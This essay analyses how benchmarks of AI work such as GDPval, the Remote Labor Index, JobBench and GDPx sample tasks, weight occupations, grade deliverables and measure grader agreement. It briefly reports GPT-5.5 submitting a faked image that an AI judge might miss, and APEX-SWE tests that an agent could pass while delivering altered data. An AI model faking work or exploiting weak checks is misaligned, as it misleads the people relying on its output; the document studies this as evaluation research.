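| Interactive digital | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| Physical | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| All paid work | 100% | | 30% |

The system can do 30% of this economy's paid work. It would score 80% on a test made up entirely of self-contained digital tasks and 47% (28 points out of 60) on a test of all digital work. If "most" means more than half, the system passes only the test of self-contained digital tasks.

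The narrow list would also be a poor guide to further progress. A perfect score on self-contained work would raise the total to only 34%. To reach half of all wages from there, the system would have to do 70% of the interactive work instead of 30%, or do much more of the physical work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both consist of self-contained digital work, so their scores correspond to the 80% in this example, not the 30%.

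### Where the lists come from

O\*NET is the broadest sampling frame (the list a sample comes from) that builders of task-share tests use. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,797 rows, each giving one task for one occupation. One row for survey researchers, for example, covers preparing and presenting summaries of survey data, including tables, graphs and fact sheets. The file includes manual jobs as well as office jobs, so a tester who wanted to cover all paid work could start there. But someone still has to turn each one-line description into an assignment, and the details they add can make it easy or hard.

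The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by starting from freelance work on Upwork, where a client has usually written a brief and agreed a price. But a marketplace lists only the work people buy in separate pieces. A payroll manager, for example, may spend half the week answering colleagues' questions and correcting small errors, which her employer pays for but hardly anyone would commission as a project.

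Usage records have a different weakness as a sampling frame, because people mostly bring AI the work they expect it to help with. Anthropic (2026) found that researchers had already rated 97% of the tasks in its first four Economic Index reports, in 2023, as ones a language model could in theory speed up. This is good evidence for the ratings, but it also means that a test built from usage records would contain very few tasks that AI can't help with, so a high pass rate would be unsurprising.

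Asking workers directly gives somewhat different results. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, ran a nationally representative US survey that linked AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. They argue that measures based on chat records assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. This is plausible, since a request to shorten an email could come from almost any office worker. They also describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. A task can therefore appear in usage records even though most workers who do it don't use AI for it.

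### Seventy-nine missing tasks

O\*NET is incomplete too. A Stanford project rebuilt the task lists of six occupations by interviewing people who work in them (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, *TaskNet*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), the researchers collected 2,726 reports of tasks from 132 workers and condensed them into 202 statements, which analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted. Another 318 workers rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

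Of the 202 statements, 79 had no equivalent in O\*NET and 58 revised an existing description. TaskNet matched only 75% of O\*NET's 118 entries for these occupations, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of those may be obsolete, and others may be so rare that nobody interviewed mentioned them.

Gaps of this size could easily change whether a system does "most" of the tasks. If an AI system can do 59 of the 118 official tasks, exactly half, adding 79 tasks that it can't do would cut its share to 30%, and adding 79 that it can do would raise it to 70%. The true share would probably be somewhere between the two, and it could differ by occupation. In *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that some estimates of occupations' exposure to AI rose and others fell when they were recalculated.

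A further check suggests that counting missing tasks exaggerates how much O\*NET misses. The researchers searched both inventories for tasks reported by workers whose interviews they hadn't used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of these tasks and O\*NET covered 79%. The 79 additions make up 39% of TaskNet's list, but O\*NET lacked only 21% of the tasks these workers reported, so many of the additions are probably tasks that relatively few people do. The two lists covered almost equal shares of the tasks in employers' job postings, at 72.5% and 70.2%.

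EconoTimes cites a research post by the company Mercor that attributed five new or reshaped tasks to AI adoption, including evaluating AI systems in software engineering and reviewing legal material written by AI. Such changes could bias a test that keeps using an old task list. If AI takes over a lawyer's drafting and she spends that time checking its drafts, the old list will show AI doing a growing share of her job but omit the checking.

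TaskNet covers only six occupations, and Nordqvist cautions that other jobs may not show the same gap.

### What the filters remove

After choosing a sampling frame, testers exclude the parts they can't use. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages for 831 occupations before narrowing GDPval to 44. They required at least 60% of an occupation's tasks to be digital. Because this rule applies to whole occupations, GDPval leaves out all the digital work in an occupation where 59% of tasks are digital. It also leaves out the physical tasks in the occupations it includes.

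The $3 trillion a year that GDPval reports as its occupations' earnings includes pay for everything these workers do. If pay were spread evenly across tasks and every occupation only just met the rule that 60% of its tasks be digital, the digital part would be worth $1.8 trillion. GDPval's other exclusions reduce that figure further.

Patwardhan and colleagues also claim that GDPval covers the majority of the work activities that O\*NET tracks for each occupation. This claim applies to the full set of GDPval tasks, not to the 220 public ones behind the headline scores. Work activities are much broader than tasks. O\*NET has about 2,000 detailed work activities, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of the survey by Bick and colleagues. So a test can cover most of an occupation's activities and still omit most of its tasks. O\*NET lists roughly 20 tasks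 per occupation, so GDPval's five public tasks per occupation would cover about a quarter of the list if each matched a different O\*NET task.

A benchmark can be named after a profession while including only a small fraction of its work, as Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. They sorted O\*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of activity that recur across jobs, such as analysis and record-keeping, and want testers to report which of these they tested. In their example, compiling a table of figures from several reports could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and people would judge the table by different standards in each case. Under their proposal, a result for "social workers" would instead be reported as a result for the particular kinds of paperwork that the system did.

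The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, client contact, teamwork, some routine writing and back-end programming, which is the part of software that users don't see. Including client contact and teamwork would probably lower the score, because they are harder for an agent that works alone, while including back-end programming and the routine writing would probably raise it, because language models are relatively strong at both. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a score for all remote work could be higher or lower.

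### Most test tasks come from computing

When benchmark builders choose their own tasks, they mostly choose programming. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. (The lead author is a different Wang from TaskNet's.) They had GPT-5 match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to job families and work activities in O\*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

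The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which they calculate as 7.6% of US employment. Handa and colleagues' comparison put it nearer 4%, but on either figure the field is a small part of the workforce. Several other fields are largely digital and hardly appear in the benchmarks:

| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
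| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think these gaps exist because benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results. A programmer's code can be checked with tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager made the right decision. Benchmarks also concentrate on finding information and working with computers, and include little interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. The usual explanation, that AI agents can't be expected to do physical work, doesn't account for these gaps.

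GDPval does better than the rest on breadth. Wang and colleagues report coverage as percentages, which match whole numbers out of O\*NET's 23 job families and 41 general work activities:

| Benchmark | Tasks they examined | Job families covered | Work activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 | 24 of 41 |
| GAIA | 300 | 11 of 23 | 11 of 41 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 of 23 | 7 of 41 |
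| SWE-Lancer | 198 | 2 of 23 | 5 of 41 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 of 23 | 35 of 41 |

A benchmark needs only one task from a job family to cover it, which is a very low bar. GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, covers as many families as GDPval does. The Remote Labor Index's row is based on nine of its few published projects and may understate the range of the private ones. Even by this low standard, none of the 43 benchmarks covered ten of the 23 families. Weighting can't correct for this gap because there are no results for those families to weight.

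### Wages, revenue or workers' wishes

Testers who agree on the tasks can still disagree about how much each should count. GDPval uses total wages to choose its occupations but not to weight them, so general and operations managers have the same influence on the score as concierges, who as a group earn less than a hundredth as much.

If a model matched professionals on 40% of the managers' tasks and 90% of the concierges', the two occupations together would score 65% with equal weights and 40% with wage weights. For *n* occupations, where *wᵢ* is an occupation's share of wages and *sᵢ* is the model's score in it, switching from equal weights to wage weights changes the total by

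Σ (*wᵢ* − 1/*n*) · *sᵢ*

Weighting changes the result a lot when the model does much better or worse in the occupations with the biggest wage bills. If it does about equally well in every occupation, the weights make little difference. Patwardhan and colleagues have the numbers to try this, because they estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

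SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, thinks the strongest models should be tested in sectors that can use them very profitably, rather than on a sample based on GDP or O\*NET. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect most of the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from these sectors. Their benchmark covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and research on making AI improve itself. They deliberately left out government, insurance and real estate, although real estate is the largest of GDPval's nine sectors.

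SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard lists 206 tasks. At launch in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Readers used to GDPval scores above 80% might conclude that AI is very bad at the most valuable work.

Opus 5.5's overall score of 12.0% can't be read as the share of work in the 11 domains that AI can do, because SemiAnalysis chose the tasks partly for being difficult. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write a finance or cybersecurity task that current models solve less than 20% of the time. A benchmark built to that standard will have low scores whatever year it is built. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. If the overall score is a plain average of the domains, removing those two would raise Opus 5.5 to 14.7%. Safety filters also sometimes block Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from working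 on cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, so a low score there may reflect what the developer permits rather than what the model can do.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to economic value as the main criterion for a different reason: it treats workers as costs to be replaced. They surveyed more than 1,500 workers, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over the duties of their own occupation. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3, then ranked those by total wages to help decide which to include. They discarded duties that they couldn't turn into a digital task with a checkable result, and ended up with 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

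The duty reporters most wanted to hand over was checking facts against reference material. In the JobBench task, the agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where the limits were exceeded, and identify the communities at high risk. The GDPval task that Li and colleagues compare it with requires an edited article based on an already assembled packet of sources. Both tasks are part of a reporter's job, but a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

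GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. The choice of tasks explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores, because the tests also grade differently. JobBench gives credit only when the work passes every check in a chain, while on GDPval an expert judges which of two deliverables is better.

JobBench itself allows a fairer comparison. Its easier half covers the same occupations with the same kind of grading, but the files conflict less often and the agent doesn't need to search the web. Scores there were 26 to 31 points higher, which would put GPT-5.4 between 65% and 70%. Changing the difficulty of the tasks alone can therefore move a system from well below 50% to well above it. Weighting by wages doesn't correct for this, because wage data don't show how difficult a typical task is.

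The weights can also change which model ranks first. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 overall on JobBench's harder half, 45.9% to 42.7%, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead in business and finance, 47.7% to 46.1%. A bank and a design studio could reasonably prefer different models from the same results.

Some evidence suggests that weights often matter less than this argument implies. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 professional questions drawn from sources such as regulators and licensing bodies. Weighting the answers by each occupation's wage bill didn't significantly change the models' ranking and changed their scores only modestly. But *ORQA* had already allocated its questions to broad occupational groups in proportion to wages, so there wasn't much left for the weights to change. The questions also test knowledge, such as what concentration of anaesthetic gas is acceptable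 while a vet operates on a large animal, and a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to do the job.

ORQA scores vary widely between occupations. GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% of all questions correctly, but none of those for actuaries, sheet metal workers or fish and game wardens. Each occupation has only about four questions, so a zero is weak evidence about any one of them, but the spread is a reason not to assume that a good average applies to every job.

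Of the three approaches to weighting, wages fit OpenAI's definition best, because they roughly measure what employers think the work is worth. GDPx is more useful for predicting where AI companies will earn money next. JobBench tests whether AI can do the work people would be glad to give up, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI could do the work they want to keep. Li and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers.

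### What the margin of error covers

Chance adds another source of error, because a different sample from the same list would give a somewhat different score. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, or 15.8%. The standard error is

√(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.6 points either way. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for low percentages, puts the 95% interval at about 12% to 21%. For the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed in November, the same method gives about 35% to 48%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it fell short of half.

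Success rates estimated from small groups of tasks are much less certain. GDPx averages about 19 tasks per domain, and a model that failed all 19 could still have a true success rate of around 15% on tasks of that kind.

These intervals assume that the testers drew their sample at random from the work they want to describe. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and projects under confidentiality agreements were unlikely to be included, however typical they were. The interval of 12% to 21% at best applies to other projects that the same process would have found.

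Selection bias can easily exceed the margin of error. Suppose the excluded categories make up half of all remote work. Fable 5's true share of remote work would be 33% if it could do 50% of the excluded work, and 8% if it could do none of it. Both figures are well outside the interval. Testing 24,000 projects from the original categories would narrow the margin to about half a point either way, but the estimate would still be close to 16%.

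## Who grades the work and what counts as good enough

A score also depends on who judges the work and how good it has to be. In 2025 GPT-5 lost about 61% of its GDPval comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts from the same occupations and asked them how bad the work was.

| Experts' rating of the losing work | Share of ratings | Equivalent share of all GPT-5's work |
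|---|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | 23% | 14% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% | 29% |
| Bad, and unfit for use | about 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% | 2% |

(The researchers report the 23%, the 3%, and a combined 29% for bad and catastrophic work. The other figures follow from these.)

Bad work included rambling or irrelevant answers. Catastrophic work would have caused harm if someone had used it, for example by insulting a customer or giving a patient the wrong diagnosis.

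GPT-5 won or tied 39% of its comparisons with professionals' work, and adding the losing work that was still usable raises the share to about 82%. Whether GPT-5 did more than half of the tasks well enough therefore depends on whether its work had to be at least as good as a professional's or only usable.

The 82% is probably somewhat too high because the experts re-examined only the losses. A second opinion on the wins would have turned some into losses. Some winning deliverables may also have been unusable but still better than the human's version.

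### What each grading method can show

GDPval's graders always compare the model's work with a professional's, so their verdicts can support a claim that the model matches those professionals on those tasks. But because the comparison is only relative, the model could win even if both had written a quote that no hospital would accept. Brand and Burnham add that outsiders don't know what OpenAI does to make graders judge the work as a paying customer would instead of rewarding superficial features.

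On the Remote Labor Index, a pass is evidence that the AI's work is usable as well as on par with a professional's, because evaluators must also think a client would accept it. Work that is better than the professional's gets a separate rating. But evaluators know which version is the professional's, because they use it as their reference, so any bias for or against AI can affect their verdict.

Mazeika and colleagues tried scoring each project against a detailed rubric but found that this often wasn't enough. In design especially, an AI's work could meet the rubric's requirements and still look unprofessional.

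Rubrics work better when the requirements are facts. APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, uses a language model to check each answer against a list of facts, an approach Brand and Burnham consider reasonable. This is much cheaper than hiring experts to compare files, and it shows which parts of the work were wrong.

A rubric or an automatic test can still miss something important. Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could deliver altered data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests confirm that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list.

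Scores also depend on whether a model gets credit for each criterion it meets or only for meeting all of them. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark whose rubrics have a median of 55 criteria. Suppose a model met each of 55 criteria 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its average rubric score would be 98%, but it would meet all 55 on only about a third of tasks (0.98⁵⁵ ≈ 0.33).

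Neither number would show how the model compares with people. A rubric score supports a claim that a model matches professionals only if testers also score professionals' work with the same rubric. A model that scores 80% on a legal rubric is worse than lawyers if they average 90% and better if they average 70%.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how long tasks take people, used Gemini 3 Pro to grade models' GDPval deliverables. Gemini rated each one from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's version, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a success. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are at best a proxy for experts' preferences.

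### Ratings with no human in them

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's 220 public tasks under the name GDPval-AA. Every model works in the same scaffold. An AI judge then picks the better of two models' deliverables for the same task, without seeing the models' names. In the current version, 2.1, the company picks one judge for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

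The company converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each side. On the usual Elo scale, if two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected score of the first against the second is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix the scale, which it currently does by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

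In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points over the DeepSeek model implies an expected score of about 82% against it. The ratings can rank models, but they would look the same whether all these models were better than professionals or all were worse, so they can't support a claim about human parity.

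An earlier version included people. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that version 2 set human performance at 1,000. Claude Fable 5 then scored 1,818 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,531, according to a wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Taken at face value, these ratings give GPT-5.5 an expected score of about 96% against a professional.

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 on GDPval was 84.9%, even with ties counted as full wins, and would be lower if they counted as half. The difference may come from the scaffold, or from fitting a single scale to comparisons that are mostly between one model and another. AI judges may also rate AI work higher than human experts do. A claim of parity therefore requires including professionals' work in the comparison, but that isn't enough if the judges' criteria differ from those of the people who would use the work.

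The Remote Labor Index's Elo scores can support such a claim, because human evaluators supply the verdicts and the comparisons include the professionals' work.

### How often graders agree

GDPval's experts had 71% agreement with each other and 66% with OpenAI's automated grader. Both figures include partial agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtract the difference between two graders' scores from 1. If one grader calls a win and the other a tie, their agreement is 50%. A grader who called every comparison a tie would therefore have at least 50% agreement with any other grader.

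Chance accounts for a lot of the agreement between graders. Suppose two graders ignored the files and chose verdicts at random, in GPT-5's overall proportions of 39% for the model and 61% against. Leaving ties aside, they would agree about 52% of the time. For GPT-4o, which won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons, they would agree about 78% of the time. This helps explain why agreement was highest on the weakest models, though the researchers also note that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

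An agreement rate of 71% is a weak basis for deciding whether a model did a particular task well. Low agreement matters less for the overall score, because random disagreements largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, though a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides, would not.

The automated grader's five-point gap is larger than it looks, because if chance alone would produce 50% to 60% agreement, the gap is between a quarter and a half of what the experts achieved beyond chance. The grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Earlier research had found that models often favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, including some that required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

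Mazeika and colleagues report much higher agreement for the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%. But nearly every project failed in 2025, so evaluators would have agreed most of the time even if they had guessed. If a share *p* of verdicts are passes, the chance that two independent evaluators agree is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With 4% passes, this is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923, or 92.3%.

| Share of verdicts that are passes | Agreement expected by chance |
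|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 95.1% |
| 4% | 92.3% |
| 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 73.4% |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 51.5% |

If two evaluators each judged 1,000 projects with a pass rate of 4%, they would give 80 passes in total. With 94.4% agreement, they would disagree on 56 projects. Each of those would have one pass, leaving 24 passes on 12 projects that both accepted. So when one evaluator accepted a project, the other would accept it only 30% of the time. That's much better than the 4% expected by chance, but it isn't very reliable, which matters because the automation rate counts only passes.

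The 4% is an assumption, but the true share can't have been much lower. An agreement rate of 94.4% means that 5.6% of verdict pairs disagree. Each of those pairs contains one pass, so passes must make up at least 2.8% of individual verdicts.

Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In this example, kappa would be (94.4 − 92.3) / (100 − 92.3), or about 0.27.

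Mazeika and colleagues' checks on the verdicts are better evidence than the agreement rate. They audited every pass, and two of them re-evaluated 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But finding none in 50 is compatible with a true wrongful-rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which matters when scores are low. If evaluators had wrongly rejected that share of Manus's projects, its real automation rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

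The index's evaluators agreed less when they had to pick the better of two AI systems' work or call the work equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less often on whether work passed as AI work improved. Measuring agreement again on Fable 5.2's projects would be far more informative than the original measurement, because graders would agree by chance only about 50% of the time.

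### When a model agrees with experts

In some settings, AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) tested this on 101 professional questions. Two experts and several models marked whether each answer met each item on a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reached about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54.

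Models can also do well with less specific questions. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge chose which of two AI-written research reports was better. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. This is weak evidence that the judge was better than the experts.

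In both studies, the judge could grade the work by reading it, but many of the Remote Labor Index's deliverables are 3D models, animations or games, which a judge has to open and explore.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for these projects anyway, an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four older models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) by adjusting a single threshold until its overall pass rate roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

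| Models judged | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, and people accepted 15. If a level had required completing 15% of the projects, both new models would have reached it according to the judge and neither according to people.

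But the judge still ranked the models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. A judge can be too generous to every strong model and still rank them roughly correctly.

GPT-5.5's bathroom project, with its faked image and misshapen 3D design, shows how an AI judge could go wrong. To discover the fake, the judge has to open the design in the right program and inspect its geometry. Today's agents are still weak at operating such software, so the judge has the same weakness as the systems it grades. A person who only looked at the image might have been fooled too, but trained evaluators open the files.

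Calibration couldn't fix this, because it only adjusted the judge to the kinds of failure in the older models' work. Many of those failures were probably obvious, like the empty files and childlike drawings of 2025. As models learned to avoid obvious faults, more of their failed projects would have looked acceptable to the judge.

The critic agent in the summer 2026 set-up may have made this worse, because its revisions would tend to remove only the faults an AI inspector can see. The Center didn't test this explanation, but could do so by comparing the judge's errors with and without the critic.

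GDPval-AA's judges grade text and images that Artificial Analysis extracts from the files. This is less of a problem for a memo than for a 3D model, because text and images capture most of what matters in a memo. Extraction could still hide faults that appear only when somebody uses the file, such as spreadsheet totals that become wrong when a user changes an input.

### Ties, style, time and the professional's version

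How ties are counted can change one model's lead over another as well as its score. GPT-5.2 Pro led GPT-5.2 on GDPval by three points when ties counted as wins, and by ten when only wins counted. If a tie counted as half a win, as in Artificial Analysis's scoring, the lead would be 6.5 points (67% against 60.5%).

Combining several graders' verdicts raises a similar problem. GDPval averages them, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses the majority verdict of three. If three evaluators each accepted 20% of deliverables at random, the average acceptance rate would be 20%, but a majority would accept only about 10%. Real evaluators don't choose at random, so the effect is smaller, but a majority rule still lowers the score when passes are rare and evaluators disagree about them.

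A recognisable style, such as OpenAI models' em dashes, can affect a score even when graders don't see the model's name. Suppose a model should win or tie 52% of its comparisons, but graders recognise its style in half of them and wrongly give it a loss in a tenth of the recognised comparisons it should have won or tied. Its score would be 49.4%, just below half. Graders who favour AI work could push the score the other way.

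The Remote Labor Index's training materials warn evaluators about common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. The warnings help evaluators catch real problems, but may also make them more suspicious of AI work than of a freelancer's.

Grading time matters because finding one serious flaw is much easier than establishing that there are none. GDPval's experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals 28.9 hours. They were asked to take no more than 20 minutes, and told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable.

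Short evaluations were reasonable in 2025, when many flaws were obvious. As AI work improves, more of the remaining flaws will take longer to find, and evaluators limited to 20 minutes could pass more bad work. Mazeika and colleagues therefore expected evaluations to need more time. Auditing every pass, as they did, also takes more work as the number of passes grows.

A model's win rate also depends on the quality of the professional's version. Suppose two equally good professionals did every task and testers kept the better version. A model exactly as good as either professional would win only a third of its comparisons, because its version would have to be the best of three. GDPval used one professional per task, but reviewers sent submissions back for revision several times. If those revisions improved the deliverables as well as the instructions, the model's single attempt was compared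 with a polished version.

A poor reference has the opposite effect. In GDPval, a model can win by being slightly better than a bad deliverable. The Remote Labor Index partly guards against this because its evaluators must also ask whether a client would accept the work. For some projects, they also receive a note telling them to ignore extra features the freelancer added that the brief doesn't mention.

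### Whether one severe failure should block a pass

GPT-5 failed catastrophically on about 2% of its GDPval tasks. If it did one such task every working day and nobody checked the results, it would fail catastrophically four or five times a year. An employer might reasonably refuse to use it unsupervised, even if the rest of its work were excellent.

A task-share test barely accounts for how serious a failure is. A report that recommends fraud counts as one failed task, the same as a report that leaves out a chart. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved also omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

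Some benchmarks give no credit for a task if the work contains a severe failure. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal memo scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, such as an important fact that appears nowhere in the case documents, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Artificial Analysis introduced this rule after Harvey's studies found that invented material strongly influenced which of two otherwise thorough answers experts preferred. Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for a task on its version of AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone.

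Such a rule is useful when a deliverable could otherwise pass despite a dangerous error. It would hardly change GPT-5's GDPval score, because the experts found these catastrophic errors in deliverables that had already lost.

Testers could instead subtract a penalty from the overall score for each catastrophe. If one catastrophe cancelled out 20 usable deliverables, GPT-5's 82% would fall to about 46%, and the model would no longer do "most" of the work. But the right penalty depends on the job, so any single number would be arbitrary. Insulting a customer might lose a company one sale, while a wrong diagnosis might kill somebody.

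The strongest objection to letting severe mistakes block a pass is that people make them too. A rule that allowed none would probably disqualify most human professionals. The experts who rated severity looked only at GPT-5's work, so we don't know whether 2% is worse than the human rate. Rating the professionals' deliverables the same way would answer that, and would be fairly simple to add to the test.

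A better rule would be to publish the rate of severe failures for each occupation next to the human rate. If a system's rate were clearly higher than the human rate, it would not be given any level that implies unsupervised work. The rule could be looser for a level that describes an AI assistant, since a person might catch the errors.

Current tests have too few tasks to enforce this rule for rare failures. If a model completed all 220 public GDPval tasks without a catastrophe, its true catastrophe rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a catastrophe, more than twice the number in GDPval's full set. For a single occupation, 30 tasks without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 10%.

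## Whether self-contained tasks can stand for a job

Graders judge a deliverable against a request that somebody has already written. In most jobs, part of the work is first finding out what the client or manager wants, which files matter and what to leave out. The first question in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* is whether AI can go from narrowly scoped tasks to messier, open-ended jobs.

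There is some evidence that self-contained tasks are fair samples of work. Experts gave GDPval's public tasks an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. Plenty of real work also arrives as a clear assignment, as when a law firm partner asks a junior lawyer for a memo on a specific question. But high ratings for individual tasks don't show that the tasks together cover the job. A project manager might recognise a budget, a schedule and a status report as typical of her work, even though she spends most of her week getting people to agree on what goes in them.

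Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval supplies the full context of every task. Brand and Burnham compared it with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents and found that all three leave out the company policies, processes and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. The testers also removed confidential and personal data, which may have made the files simpler than real ones.

A test built from self-contained tasks supplies the explanation of each task, and how much this matters depends on how long the work takes to specify. If a manager needs ten minutes to explain a task that takes a day, the test leaves out very little. It leaves out most of the work if she and her team need three days of meetings to agree on what the task is.

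### Shorter prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by shortening GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. For example, a shortened request for the golf club's booking guide might omit which document lists the steps and that the guide has to work on paper. GPT-5 did worse on the short requests, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

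The experiment is good evidence that clear instructions had been helping GPT-5, but weak evidence of how much. It used an earlier version of the public task set, so its results aren't comparable with GPT-5's headline score of 39%. The comparison with the professional is also somewhat unfair, because the person who produced the reference deliverable had written the original request and knew everything the short version left out. GPT-5 could have lost for failing to guess a format that another professional wouldn't have guessed either. Giving the short requests to a second professional would show how much of the drop was due to the model. Letting the model ask questions would also make the test more realistic, since an employee who gets a vague request usually asks what it means.

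A modest drop could still keep a system from reaching a level. Suppose a system completes 80% of assignments with a full brief and 35% of those with a vague one. If 60% of a worker's assignments are vague, the system completes 53% of them overall. If 70% are vague, it completes 48.5% and no longer does "most" of the work. GDPval doesn't measure how many assignments arrive with a full brief, so we can't tell from its score which case is more realistic.

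### Cluttered folders

APEX-Agents makes the agent search for the information it needs. In one task, a lawyer wants to know whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the European Union's privacy law. The task's folder contains information about the breach and articles about that law, but also files about an unrelated client and about privacy laws outside the EU. Other folders include duplicate files and half-finished projects. By contrast, about a third of GDPval tasks have no reference files, and the rest include only what the task needs.

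Brand and Burnham's comparison makes it possible to check whether clutter explains the differences between scores:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts devised them | Real freelance projects | Experts devised them to be hard for models |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
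| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
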